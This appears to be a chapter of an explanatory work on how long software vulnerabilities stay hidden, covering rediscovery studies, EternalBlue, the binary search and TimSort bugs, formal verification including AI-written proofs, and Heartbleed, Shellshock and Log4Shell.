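A government that keeps a vulnerability secret needs to know how likely others are to find it. Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a stockpile. In the procedure Ablon's slides describe, the group adds new finds for a year, then checks which flaws have become public, removes them and starts again. In the median year, 5.76% of the stock had become public. With checks every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. When no flaws were removed, 40% had become public after 14 years.

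The security firm Risk Based Security, in a critique on Flashpoint's website, argued that such a wide range casts doubt on the result. Some of the range is expected, because other people find more vulnerabilities in 14 years than in 90 days. But the median is a poor summary for short periods, because it was zero for 30-day periods even though exploits kept becoming public.

The annual figure has a more serious problem, because it doesn't fit the 6.9-year lifetime. If others found a constant 5.76% of the exploits each year, the mean lifetime would be about 17 years. There are at least three reasons for the mismatch:

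- The stock included exploits that the lifetime estimate left out. In a typical year, about 29% of it consisted of flaws that a rewrite had removed or whose status was uncertain.
- An exploit found in December counted towards that year's stock, although other people had had only a few weeks to find it.
- The median gives little weight to bad years, and the share lost varied a lot from year to year.

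The 5.7% figure is therefore the typical yearly loss from this stockpile. It is too low an estimate of the chance that a newly found vulnerability will become public within a year.

### Duplicate reports in browsers and Android

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used public and company bug records to measure rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. They counted how many vulnerabilities at least two parties had reported. They included only flaws that the developers had rated high or critical, except for some medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL.

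| Software | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. Flaws can still be rediscovered later, but few of those rediscoveries are recorded because a second finder has little reason to report a flaw once the developers have published a fix. Records can also be incomplete, as with OpenSSL's, which list only one of the two teams that independently found its Heartbleed flaw in 2014.

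These figures correct the first version of the paper, from July 2017, which put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. That version's abstract also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government already knew about and had kept secret.

The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) objected that Chrome's developers merge bug records for many reasons, so a merged record doesn't prove rediscovery. Much of the Chrome data also seemed to come from fuzzing. According to the blog, a rediscovery rate of 5% a year matches the experience of people who find vulnerabilities for a living, and 20% would make them suspect the data.

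In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier conceded two errors. Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and some people had reported the same bug twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew the claim about government stockpiles, because nobody outside the agencies knows what kinds of vulnerabilities the stockpiles contain.

The Chrome figure was 13.8% at first. It fell to 6.2% in slides for a panel with Ablon that summer, then rose to 10.8% in the October revision, after the researchers had checked the duplicates by hand. They still count flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, reasoning that attackers can run fuzzers too. That is fair, but it makes the result less relevant to flaws that fuzzers can't find.

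### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a whole stockpile with newly reported bugs. Of the 127 exploits in the lifetime analysis, 26 (20%) became public within a year of discovery, which is close to the Android figure and well above the Chrome figure. If we add the 58 exploits that were uncertain, removed by rewrites or in abandoned software, and assume that nobody else found any of those in their first year, the share is still 14%.

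The match may be partly a coincidence, because the studies compare different groups of people. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that one skilled private group already had. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, whatever their skill. Their three largest sources were two browsers and a phone operating system whose makers pay for reports, so many people search the same code. BUSBY's collection included many products that probably got less attention.

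Flaws that are easier to find also attract more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe bugs had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% at the next two levels. Ozment's 2005 study, which counted Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder, found a duplicate rate of just under 8%.

Critics of the RAND study also complained that they couldn't check its data, which remain secret. Its figures may contain mistakes that outsiders have had no chance to find. Herr and colleagues published most of their data, which let the blog's author find the problem with the Chrome duplicates.

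Neither study measures the overlap between two groups that both keep the vulnerabilities they find secret, which is what a government would most like to know. Ablon and Bogart think this overlap could be higher than their figure, because such groups may use similar methods, or lower, because a group tends to stop searching a product once it has a few working exploits. Shared tools should increase the overlap, and in 2026 separate teams using AI found some of the same flaws at about the same time.

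The two teams also drew different policy lessons. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is this common, agencies should keep fewer vulnerabilities or face closer scrutiny over them. Ablon and Bogart see a case for keeping them if rediscovery is rare, because vulnerabilities may then be so plentiful that fixing one hardly protects anyone, or so hard to find that an adversary is unlikely to have the same one. But they add that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too high if the consequences are severe.

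Rescorla argues that reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if an attacker would probably have found it anyway. A chance of 10% or 20% looks far too low for that, but it covers a year at most. Three quarters of the exploits in the RAND analysis had become public after 9.5 years. The people who found them weren't necessarily attackers, so the figure doesn't settle the argument, but a one-year rate is the wrong number for software that stays in service for a decade.

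*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to estimate how hard vulnerabilities are to find. It concludes that finding and patching them makes attackers' work harder.

### No public report

At the end of the RAND study, 79 of the 207 exploits were still secret. Anyone who looked up one of these flaws would have found no CVE entry, patch or report of an attack. There were also other groups like BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart report an estimate that about two dozen companies sold exploits to the United States and its allies, and they had no data on what other countries held.

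BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, so at least two parties knew about each of those flaws from the start. Seven of the nine became public, after an average of 1.4 years. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that flaws stay secret for less time when more people know about them.

A public report may include only part of what someone knows privately about a flaw. One CVE entry described a flaw as a way to crash a program, while BUSBY was using it to gain extra privileges. In another case, Microsoft fixed a flaw in one of its products, but the same code remained in another company's product, where nobody had reported the problem.

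Bilge and Dumitras searched download records for attacks that exploited vulnerabilities before disclosure. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, including 11 for which nobody had previously reported these attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days. That is much shorter than BUSBY's mean of 6.9 years, but a group may hold an exploit for years before using it. The search covered only vulnerabilities that had since become public and about four years of records, so it could not detect attacks on vulnerabilities that stayed secret or attacks from before the records began.

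The open records that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy searched in 2026 reveal little more about private knowledge, since they seldom include a discovery date.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without any action by the user.

The flaw was in how Windows corrected the recorded length of a list of file attributes it received. After working out how much of the list was valid, Windows rewrote only the lower half of the number, as if someone corrected 100 to 99 by changing only the last two digits and got 199. Windows then reserved memory for the shorter list but copied the longer one into it, so the extra data overwrote whatever came next.

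| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Windows XP, the oldest version Microsoft later patched, goes on sale |
| 2012 or earlier | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes the exploit |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

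If the flaw was already in the first release of XP, it was more than 15 years old when Microsoft fixed it. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. For comparison, the median exploit in BUSBY's collection stayed secret for 5.1 years.

WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. NotPetya also spread by other means, including stolen passwords, so EternalBlue caused only part of that damage.

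Both attacks came after the patch, and many victims hadn't installed it. This supports Rescorla's point that publicity can do more damage than secrecy. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, Microsoft would have routinely patched XP, which it supported until 2014. Users would also have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. An earlier patch would have given attackers something to study too, though they would not have had a finished NSA exploit to copy.

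EternalBlue became public through a theft, and rediscovery rates don't count thefts. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been found in other people's attacks and patched. They warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate because nobody knows what else the NSA held.

Outsiders may have obtained some of these tools before the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that an espionage group called Buckeye had been using a version of an NSA tool since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Buckeye installed it using another flaw in Windows file sharing, which Microsoft fixed in the same update as the EternalBlue flaw. Symantec thought that Buckeye might have built its version after observing an NSA attack. At least two groups of attackers therefore knew about the flaw before Microsoft or the public did.

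## Binary search and TimSort: errors in standard algorithms

Most programmers search and sort lists with the routines in their language's standard library, so these routines get far more use than most code. Two of them still contained errors for years. One error surfaced when users' data became large enough to trigger it, and researchers found the other while trying to prove the code correct.

### The overflow in binary search

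Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. A list of a billion entries takes only about 30 steps. The program keeps track of the first and last positions that are still possible, and computes the middle one as

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps round to a negative number that is 4,294,967,296 below the true value. Suppose a program searches a very long array (a numbered list) between positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000. The sum should be 2,500,000,000, but the computer gets

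2,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296,

and the midpoint is −897,483,648. No array has a position with that number, so Java stops with an error. The language C doesn't check positions, and the result there is unpredictable.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described this error in code he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years when it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's respected 1986 textbook, *Programming Pearls*, contained the same mistake. The book grew out of a column in Communications of the ACM, and the column on binary search dates from December 1983, more than 22 years before Bloch's article. Bentley used binary search to teach careful programming, and when he asked new doctoral students to write one in a class that Bloch attended, most of their versions were wrong.

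Bentley had proved the textbook program correct and tested it. He assumed in the proof that the faulty line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not for computer integers.

The tests missed the error because it occurs only in arrays of more than about 1.07 billion elements. Even at one byte per element, such an array would fill a gigabyte of memory, and Bloch calls arrays of this size inconceivable in the 1980s. By 2006 they were common at Google. Even then, a test on a long array could easily pass. For example, a search of a whole array of 1.3 billion elements fails only if the target belongs in the last quarter.

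In Adams's model of IBM's software, each defect had a fixed failure rate. But the binary search error could not cause a failure on a computer with too little memory to hold a long enough array, and its failure rate rose as memory grew, although nobody had changed the code.

One fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. Bloch first suggested a different fix for C, but the language's rules don't guarantee that it works. Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the article in February 2008, 20 months after publishing it.

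### TimSort's stack of runs

Tim Peters designed the sorting algorithm TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. It takes advantage of runs, which are stretches of data that are already in order. It scans the array from left to right, finding runs and merging neighbouring ones until only one is left. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end.

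After adding a run to the stack, TimSort merges runs so that each one should be longer than the next, and also longer than the next two combined. Under this condition, if the newest run has 16 elements, the ones before it must have at least 17, 34, 52 and 87. The lengths grow so quickly that a short stack is enough. If the condition always held, even the longest array Java allows would need no more than 39 entries, and Java reserved 40.

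The program checked the condition only for the three newest runs, on the assumption that the older ones still satisfied it. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give an example where this fails. Suppose the stack contains runs of these lengths, with the newest last:

120, 80, 25, 20, 30

The run of 25 is shorter than the next two combined, so the program merges 25 and 20:

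120, 80, 45, 30

Now 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so the program stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the condition for a run that the program no longer checks.

### How a failed proof found the error

De Gouw and colleagues, who first published the error in 2015, came across it while trying to verify TimSort with KeY, a formal verification tool. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that code meets a written specification. In KeY, the user specifies what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees. KeY then steps through the code using symbols instead of actual values and tries to derive the guarantee for every permitted input at once.

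For TimSort's merging step, KeY could not prove that the fourth-newest run, the run of 120 in the example, satisfies the condition. The failed proof showed which check was missing, and the fix was to check four runs instead of three.

The broken condition does no harm in the example, and TimSort still sorts the array correctly. But an array designed to break the condition repeatedly leaves too many short runs on the stack, which then overflows and crashes the program. De Gouw and colleagues worked out how many entries the worst arrays would need:

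| Array length | Entries needed | Java's stack before the 2013 repair | Java's stack after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19 | 24 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 | 40 |

Java's developers had already noticed that the stack could overflow. In *Please review fix for 8011944*, Riggs (2013) proposed enlarging it and noted that the problem dated from the original Java version of TimSort. Riggs could not find out how the original sizes were chosen, according to an exchange with Bateman (2013). The new size was sufficient for medium arrays, but the stack for long arrays stayed at 40 entries. Android had not adopted even this repair by 2015, so an array of only 65,536 elements could cause a crash there.

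### The repairs in Python and Java

The error had been in Python for about 12 years. Peters (2015) pointed out that no existing machine had enough memory to trigger it, because Python's stack was much larger than Java's. According to a calculation quoted in *Bug in timsort!?* (Angelico, 2015), an overflow would take more than 2^49 elements, whose pointers alone would fill over 4,096 terabytes. Peters gave the problem low priority but still wanted it fixed. Python soon added the missing check, and Android made a similar fix.

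The report to Java's developers, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, proposed either adding the check or raising the largest stack size from 40 to 49. The developers raised the size. Priima (2015) says in *8072909* that he looked only briefly at the researchers' paper and did not evaluate the proof. The next day Priima tested the new size on an array of almost the maximum length, and the sort succeeded.

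The limit of 49 entries was still too small. Auger, Jugé and colleagues found an input that needs 50 while studying how fast the method runs (*On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, 2018). De Gouw's team had calculated 49 in a pen-and-paper analysis, which wrongly assumed that two neighbouring runs could never both break the condition. Priima's test probably succeeded because it used the worst case from the same analysis. OpenJDK records another repair, in Java versions 11.0.1 and 12.

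Auger and colleagues count three successive mistakes about the size of the stack in Java's TimSort, although they consider a crash from ordinary data very unlikely. De Gouw's team had preferred the added check, partly because they could prove with KeY that it worked. They had no machine-checked proof for a stack size of 49.

### Later proofs about standard libraries

*Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) describes another Java error like the one in binary search. Java's linked list can grow without limit, but its code did not properly handle integer overflow. The library it belongs to had received plenty of attention, with 877 bugs reported over the years. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues report a proof that Java's other main sorting routine is correct, although a condition stated in its comments is false.

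Proofs like these take a lot of skilled labor. Proving most of TimSort correct took about three person-months, and proving seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. AI is now reducing that labor. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that found new proofs for 217 statements about Rust's standard library, 73% of them on the first attempt. People had already proved all of these statements, so this was a test of the agent, not a search for bugs.

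Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that found bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project used existing fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library. For each of 239 harnesses, Claude had to prove that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. When it found a real bug, it patched the library and wrote the proof for the patched version instead. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, the project found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

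By contrast, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that a project to verify the library found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. They credit the library's existing tests for this. Rust prevents most memory errors, but the library contains thousands of functions marked "unsafe", in which programmers have to prevent some of these errors themselves. As part of this work, a tool that generates proof tasks automatically verified 11,970 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions.

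That may be right, but 85% of the verified functions were ordinary safe ones, where memory errors are less likely. The tool also skipped 9,635 functions that work with many data types, and it can't detect data races, in which simultaneous operations interfere with each other. The project found some wrong results in functions that process several numbers at once, but only through random testing. Language models turned programmers' comments into draft specifications, which people then had to review.

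### What a proof covers

A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Random testing would almost never find the bug in the earlier program that mishandles a single eight-byte value, but any attempt to prove that the program handles every value correctly would fail. A proof can also reveal a bug before the hardware to trigger it is widely available. If Bentley's proof had used 32-bit integers, it would have revealed the overflow in 1983, long before most people could have built a large enough array to trigger it.

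The proof therefore has to treat numbers as the computer does. KeY offers three ways to handle Java's integers. One gives them no upper limit, so the faulty binary search would pass as correct. De Gouw and colleagues used the other two. One of these reproduces the wrapping exactly, and the other normally allows a proof only if no overflow can occur.

Proof tools can have the same gap between ideal and actual behaviour. Lean is a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the part's position was an extremely large number, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. One could use that contradiction to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This works only in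 proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, and Lean lists that reliance among a proof's assumptions.

### Bugs in verified software

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. They proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026, Claude ran 105 million fuzzing tests on the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one in an unverified part of lean-zip and one in Lean itself:

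- The code for reading archive files had no proofs. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data made it run out of memory and crash.
- The Lean runtime, which supports every Lean program, could reserve too little memory. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write past the end of that space.

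The second bug is the binary search error again, almost 20 years after Bloch's article and with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The lack of memory errors in the verified code is encouraging, but the proofs aren't the only reason for it, because Lean prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs.

An older case is CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. According to the same article, researchers tested it in 2011 with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the unverified part that first processes the code, but none in the verified parts that optimise it.

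Proof checkers can have bugs too. Openwall (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's checker and an independent one accepted it. Three days later, another user traced the result to a bug in Lean's checker. Such a bug matters most when people accept proofs from someone they don't trust, because someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger it.

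A more ordinary danger is correctly proving a statement that is too weak. De Gouw and colleagues proved that the repaired TimSort always finishes without crashing. They had also hoped to prove that it sorts, but gave that up as too ambitious after they found the error. A routine that did nothing would meet their specification for the method as a whole.

Lim and colleagues raise a similar objection to proofs based on fuzz harnesses, because a harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order. They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its reading function should limit each request to the data that is left, but it checks against the total length instead. If a program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte text, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that the harness never crashes would be correct even though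 the library has the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls. Proofs using these harnesses would cover all correct uses of a library, but the proofs are harder to write because the sequences can be any length. The team has published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge for AI provers.

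## Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell

Anyone could read TimSort's code during the years it contained its error. Supporters of open-source software often argue that such openness exposes mistakes. The best-known version of the argument is Eric Raymond's claim, in the 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell, three famous vulnerabilities in open-source programs, challenge that claim.

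| Flaw | Software | Entered the code | Discovered | Hidden lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 31 December 2011 | 21 March 2014 | 2.2 years |
| Shellshock | Bash, a command interpreter | August 1989 | 12 September 2014 | 25.1 years |
| Log4Shell | Log4j, a logging library | 18 July 2013 | By 24 November 2021 | 8.4 years |

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections between computers, including those between browsers and websites. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were also vulnerable.

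Heartbleed was a flaw in how OpenSSL handled the heartbeat extension, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. If a message of 5 bytes arrived with a stated length of 60,000, OpenSSL returned the 5 bytes and the next 59,995 bytes from its own memory. Those extra bytes could include passwords or the site's secret encryption key. Several other encryption libraries correctly discarded such messages, and OpenSSL's developers needed only a few lines of code to do the same.

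*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) says that the programmer who wrote the extension was trying to avoid vulnerabilities, and that another developer reviewed the code before accepting it. Neither noticed that the check was missing. The code reached users in March 2012, in OpenSSL 1.0.1.

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 while reviewing OpenSSL's source code. Google patched its own servers that day and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. On 2 April, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw with a new addition to their fuzzer, which examined a program's replies as well as watching for crashes. It flagged a reply that was much larger than the request and contained suspicious data. OpenSSL's developers released the fix on 7 April, after learning that a second group had found the flaw.

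The two discoveries came 12 days apart, after the bug had gone unreported for more than two years. The timing may be a coincidence, but Apple had announced a serious bug in its own encryption code that February, which may have led more people to examine encryption libraries.

Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks for Heartbleed attacks that predated the announcement and found none. This is good evidence against widespread scanning during the periods they could check, but their records cover less than a third of the time since the flawed version's release, and most of the covered period has data from only one network. LinuxSecurity's *Heartbleed Exploitation* mentions two reports of possible earlier attacks, one of which may have been a false alarm. The first attack in the stored traffic came within 22 hours of the announcement.

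### Why tests and tools missed Heartbleed

Developers mostly test programs with valid input, and OpenSSL answered every valid heartbeat correctly. Wheeler argues that they should also test what happens when each part of a message is invalid. Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not have helped, because this can identify untested lines but not missing ones.

Ordinary fuzzers missed Heartbleed because they rely on crashes to detect bugs. A program that writes outside its reserved memory often crashes, but one that only reads outside it usually keeps running. AddressSanitizer, released in 2012, makes a program stop when it does either. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined it with a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. In early 2014 few people knew of this fuzzer and it worked poorly with AddressSanitizer, so it is a little unfair to fault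 earlier testers of OpenSSL for missing the flaw.

Static analysis tools look for errors in code without running it. Three commercial ones, Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, would have missed Heartbleed in normal use because OpenSSL passes data through many layers of code, and the tools take shortcuts to finish in a reasonable time and avoid too many false alarms. CodeSonar's makers had a way to trace data arriving from the network, but left it off because it was slow. When they switched it on for the right part of the code, it found the flaw. Wheeler doesn't count this as a success, because someone who already knows where a flaw is doesn't need a tool to find it.

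Lippert (2014) announced in *Heartbleed and static analysis* that Coverity had added a check for similar flaws soon after the disclosure. *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (Trail of Bits, 2014) describes another check, which a programmer started writing on a Friday night. So detecting this kind of mistake automatically was not especially difficult once people knew what to look for. CQual++, an existing free tool, reportedly found the flaw without special preparation, but only when somebody tried it after the announcement. That person said the tool was hard to run and its results were hard to interpret.

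### Shellshock

Bash reads and runs commands. Teitler explains in *DeMISTIfying Infosec* that it was the standard command interpreter on Linux and Mac OS X and also ran on many routers and other devices.

When one program starts another, it can pass along settings as environment variables, which are named pieces of text. Bash also uses them to pass on functions, which are named sequences of commands. When Bash starts, it checks for variables whose text begins like a function and reads in the definition. It should have stopped at the end of the definition, but it also ran any commands that came after it (InfoQ, 2014).

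Brian Fox, who wrote the first versions of Bash, added this feature in August 1989 and advertised it online the next month. Bash was mostly Fox's work then, so probably nobody else reviewed the change. The date was uncertain at first. Chet Ramey, who later took over Bash, had told journalists that the feature arrived in version 1.13. Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, initially agreed, then posted a correction because an old changelog showed that the feature was already in version 1.03.

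Stéphane Chazelas discovered the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014, reportedly while thinking about an earlier Bash bug. That afternoon he reported it to Ramey and several Linux distributors, warning that it was very serious. The public announcement followed on 24 September. No attacks from before that date are publicly known, but few organisations keep their logs for more than a few years, so attacks from the 1990s or 2000s would be almost impossible to find now.

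### Code that becomes vulnerable without changing

In 1989, the text in a user's environment variables normally came from that user or from programs the user had chosen to run. Someone who could put commands there could usually run them directly, so the mistake in Bash gave an attacker little extra ability.

From 1993, many web servers used a convention called CGI to pass details of each visitor's request, such as the name of the browser, to other programs through environment variables. If one of those programs was Bash, or started Bash, the visitor's text reached the faulty code in Bash. Anyone who could visit the website could then run commands on the server.

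The designers of CGI had no obvious reason to know about an obscure feature of one command interpreter, and Fox could not have planned for web servers, which did not exist yet. A careful reviewer in 1989 might have noticed the mistake and rated it minor, and that rating would have become wrong a few years later even though Bash had not changed.

The Shellshock defect was 25 years old when Chazelas found it, but it had been a serious vulnerability on web servers for about 21 years at most, so its hidden lifetime depends on the starting point. A study based on version history would record only the 25 years. The binary search error also became serious only later, as computer memories grew, but users noticed it because their programs failed, whereas nothing failed when web servers started to pass strangers' text to Bash.

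The change in how Bash was used also made the flaw harder to fix. Ramey's first patch did not work, and Wheeler describes a hurried worldwide effort to produce a better one. As long as Bash checked every variable for functions, strangers could also reach any other mistake in that part of the code. The lasting fix was to accept functions only from variables with special names that web servers don't use for visitors' data.

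### Log4Shell

Log4j records errors and other events in a Java program so that its operators can look them up later. Volunteers maintained it, and almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major security incidents, counts 28.6 million downloads of Log4j between August and November 2021.

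Log4j can replace placeholders in text with current values, such as the date. In July 2013 Ko, a user, wanted to write each web application's logs to a separate file. In *Lookup support for JNDI resources?* (2013), Ko asked whether placeholders could use JNDI, Java's standard service for looking up data and objects by name. Ralph Goers, a maintainer, replied that this should be easy to add and invited Ko to supply the code. Ko attached the code to a formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it the next day.

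Ko had asked for lookups in Log4j's configuration, which a program's operators write. But Log4j also replaced placeholders in the messages it recorded, which often contain text from strangers, such as what a visitor types into a form. Because JNDI could fetch an object from another computer, including code to run, a stranger could send text that made the program download and run the stranger's code.

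Every part worked as its developers had intended. The mistake was combining the parts without restricting who could use them, so a programmer checking each line against its description would not have found it.

The feature was not hidden either. Another user, Baligand, noticed that it was missing from a page of the manual and called the omission "too bad" in a request titled *In page "Configuration", section "Property Substitution", add "jndi" context*. The maintainers corrected the omission for version 2.6.

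At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, Mirosh and Muñoz showed that an attacker who controls the name in a JNDI lookup can run code on the server (*A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*). They warned about web applications in general, and eWeek's *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016) brought the warning to a wider audience a week later. Other researchers published related work in 2017 and 2019. The general weakness and Log4j's use of JNDI were both public, but more than five years passed before anyone reported that the weakness affected Log4j.

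A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported Log4Shell on 24 November 2021. The maintainers developed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and the first proposed change appeared on 29 November. The earliest known use of the flaw began on 1 December, and the company that recorded it thought somebody was testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which also examined classified information, found no other use before 9 December, when details appeared on the Chinese network WeChat, but it warns that many organisations do not collect data on such use.

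### Users, readers and searchers

Raymond explained the claim by saying that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the solution will be obvious to somebody. This is plausible for bugs that cause failures. A user runs into the problem and describes it, and a programmer who knows that part of the code recognises the cause.

None of these three flaws caused failures in normal use. Heartbeats worked, Bash passed on functions, and Log4j filled in its placeholders, so the millions of people who relied on this software saw no problem to report.

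Far fewer people read the code, and most of them were not looking for vulnerabilities. Log4j's maintainers considered whether Ko's feature was useful and whether it worked. Baligand wanted it described in the manual. Wheeler points out that reviewers usually have to judge a change's function and security at the same time, which makes it easy to miss a vulnerability.

The people who found the flaws had a narrower purpose. Mehta was reviewing code for security, Codenomicon's engineers had built a tool to recognise replies that leak data, and Chazelas was following up an earlier bug in the same program. Wheeler also cites an experiment by Kupsch and Miller in which experts examined one program specifically for vulnerabilities and found 15 serious ones. Of these, one commercial tool found 6 and another found 1.

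The type of reader strongly affects whether anyone notices a flaw. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing it, 100 readers have a 63% chance that at least one of them does, and 500 readers have a 99% chance. If the chance per reader is 0.01%, because hardly anyone knows this kind of error, 500 readers have only a 5% chance. Real readers aren't independent, since people with similar training tend to overlook similar things, so extra readers help less than these figures suggest.

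Log4Shell fits the second case. Before 2016, few people knew what an attacker could do with a JNDI lookup. After that, many people knew, but apparently either none of them connected this to Log4j or those who did kept quiet.

### The best defence of Raymond's claim

Raymond's claim can be defended because it requires "enough" eyeballs, and these projects had few. When Mehta found Heartbleed, only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time. Log4j's volunteers had no money for a security review in 2013. This defence is fair up to a point, but it can make the claim impossible to refute, because any bug that stayed hidden for long would count as proof that too few people were looking.

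Raymond's claim better describes what happens after discovery. His essay quotes Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, as saying that finding a problem is harder than understanding it. Heartbleed was simple to understand and repair once found, and OpenSSL's developers released the fix six days after Google told them about it. Log4j's maintainers took 16 days, partly because of their normal release process.

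Both the Bash and the Log4j repairs needed further work, but this also partly supports Raymond's claim. With many people suddenly examining Log4j, researchers had reported three more vulnerabilities in version 2 by 28 December 2021 that eight years of ordinary use had not exposed. The maintainers fixed each within days.

A published fix protects users only once they install it. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had dealt with Heartbleed within 24 hours, according to Durumeric and colleagues, but 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. After weeks of worldwide publicity about the bug, the researchers emailed a randomly chosen half of the operators they could reach. Eight days later, 39.5% of those operators had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the others.

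OpenSSL's record after 2014 is probably the best evidence that paying people to look for vulnerabilities is worthwhile. The Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative funded two full-time developers and an independent audit. OpenSSL published fewer than ten vulnerabilities in 2013, about 20 in 2014, and more than 30 in each of the next two years. Many of these flaws must have predated Heartbleed, given the long average lifetime of OpenSSL vulnerabilities.

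The new money doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Heartbleed also attracted outside researchers and fuzzing tools were getting better. Lack of money hadn't been OpenSSL's only problem, either. Wheeler mentions that the project earned most of its income from contracts for specific work and had even turned some money away. Contracts for new features don't fund a search for mistakes in existing code.

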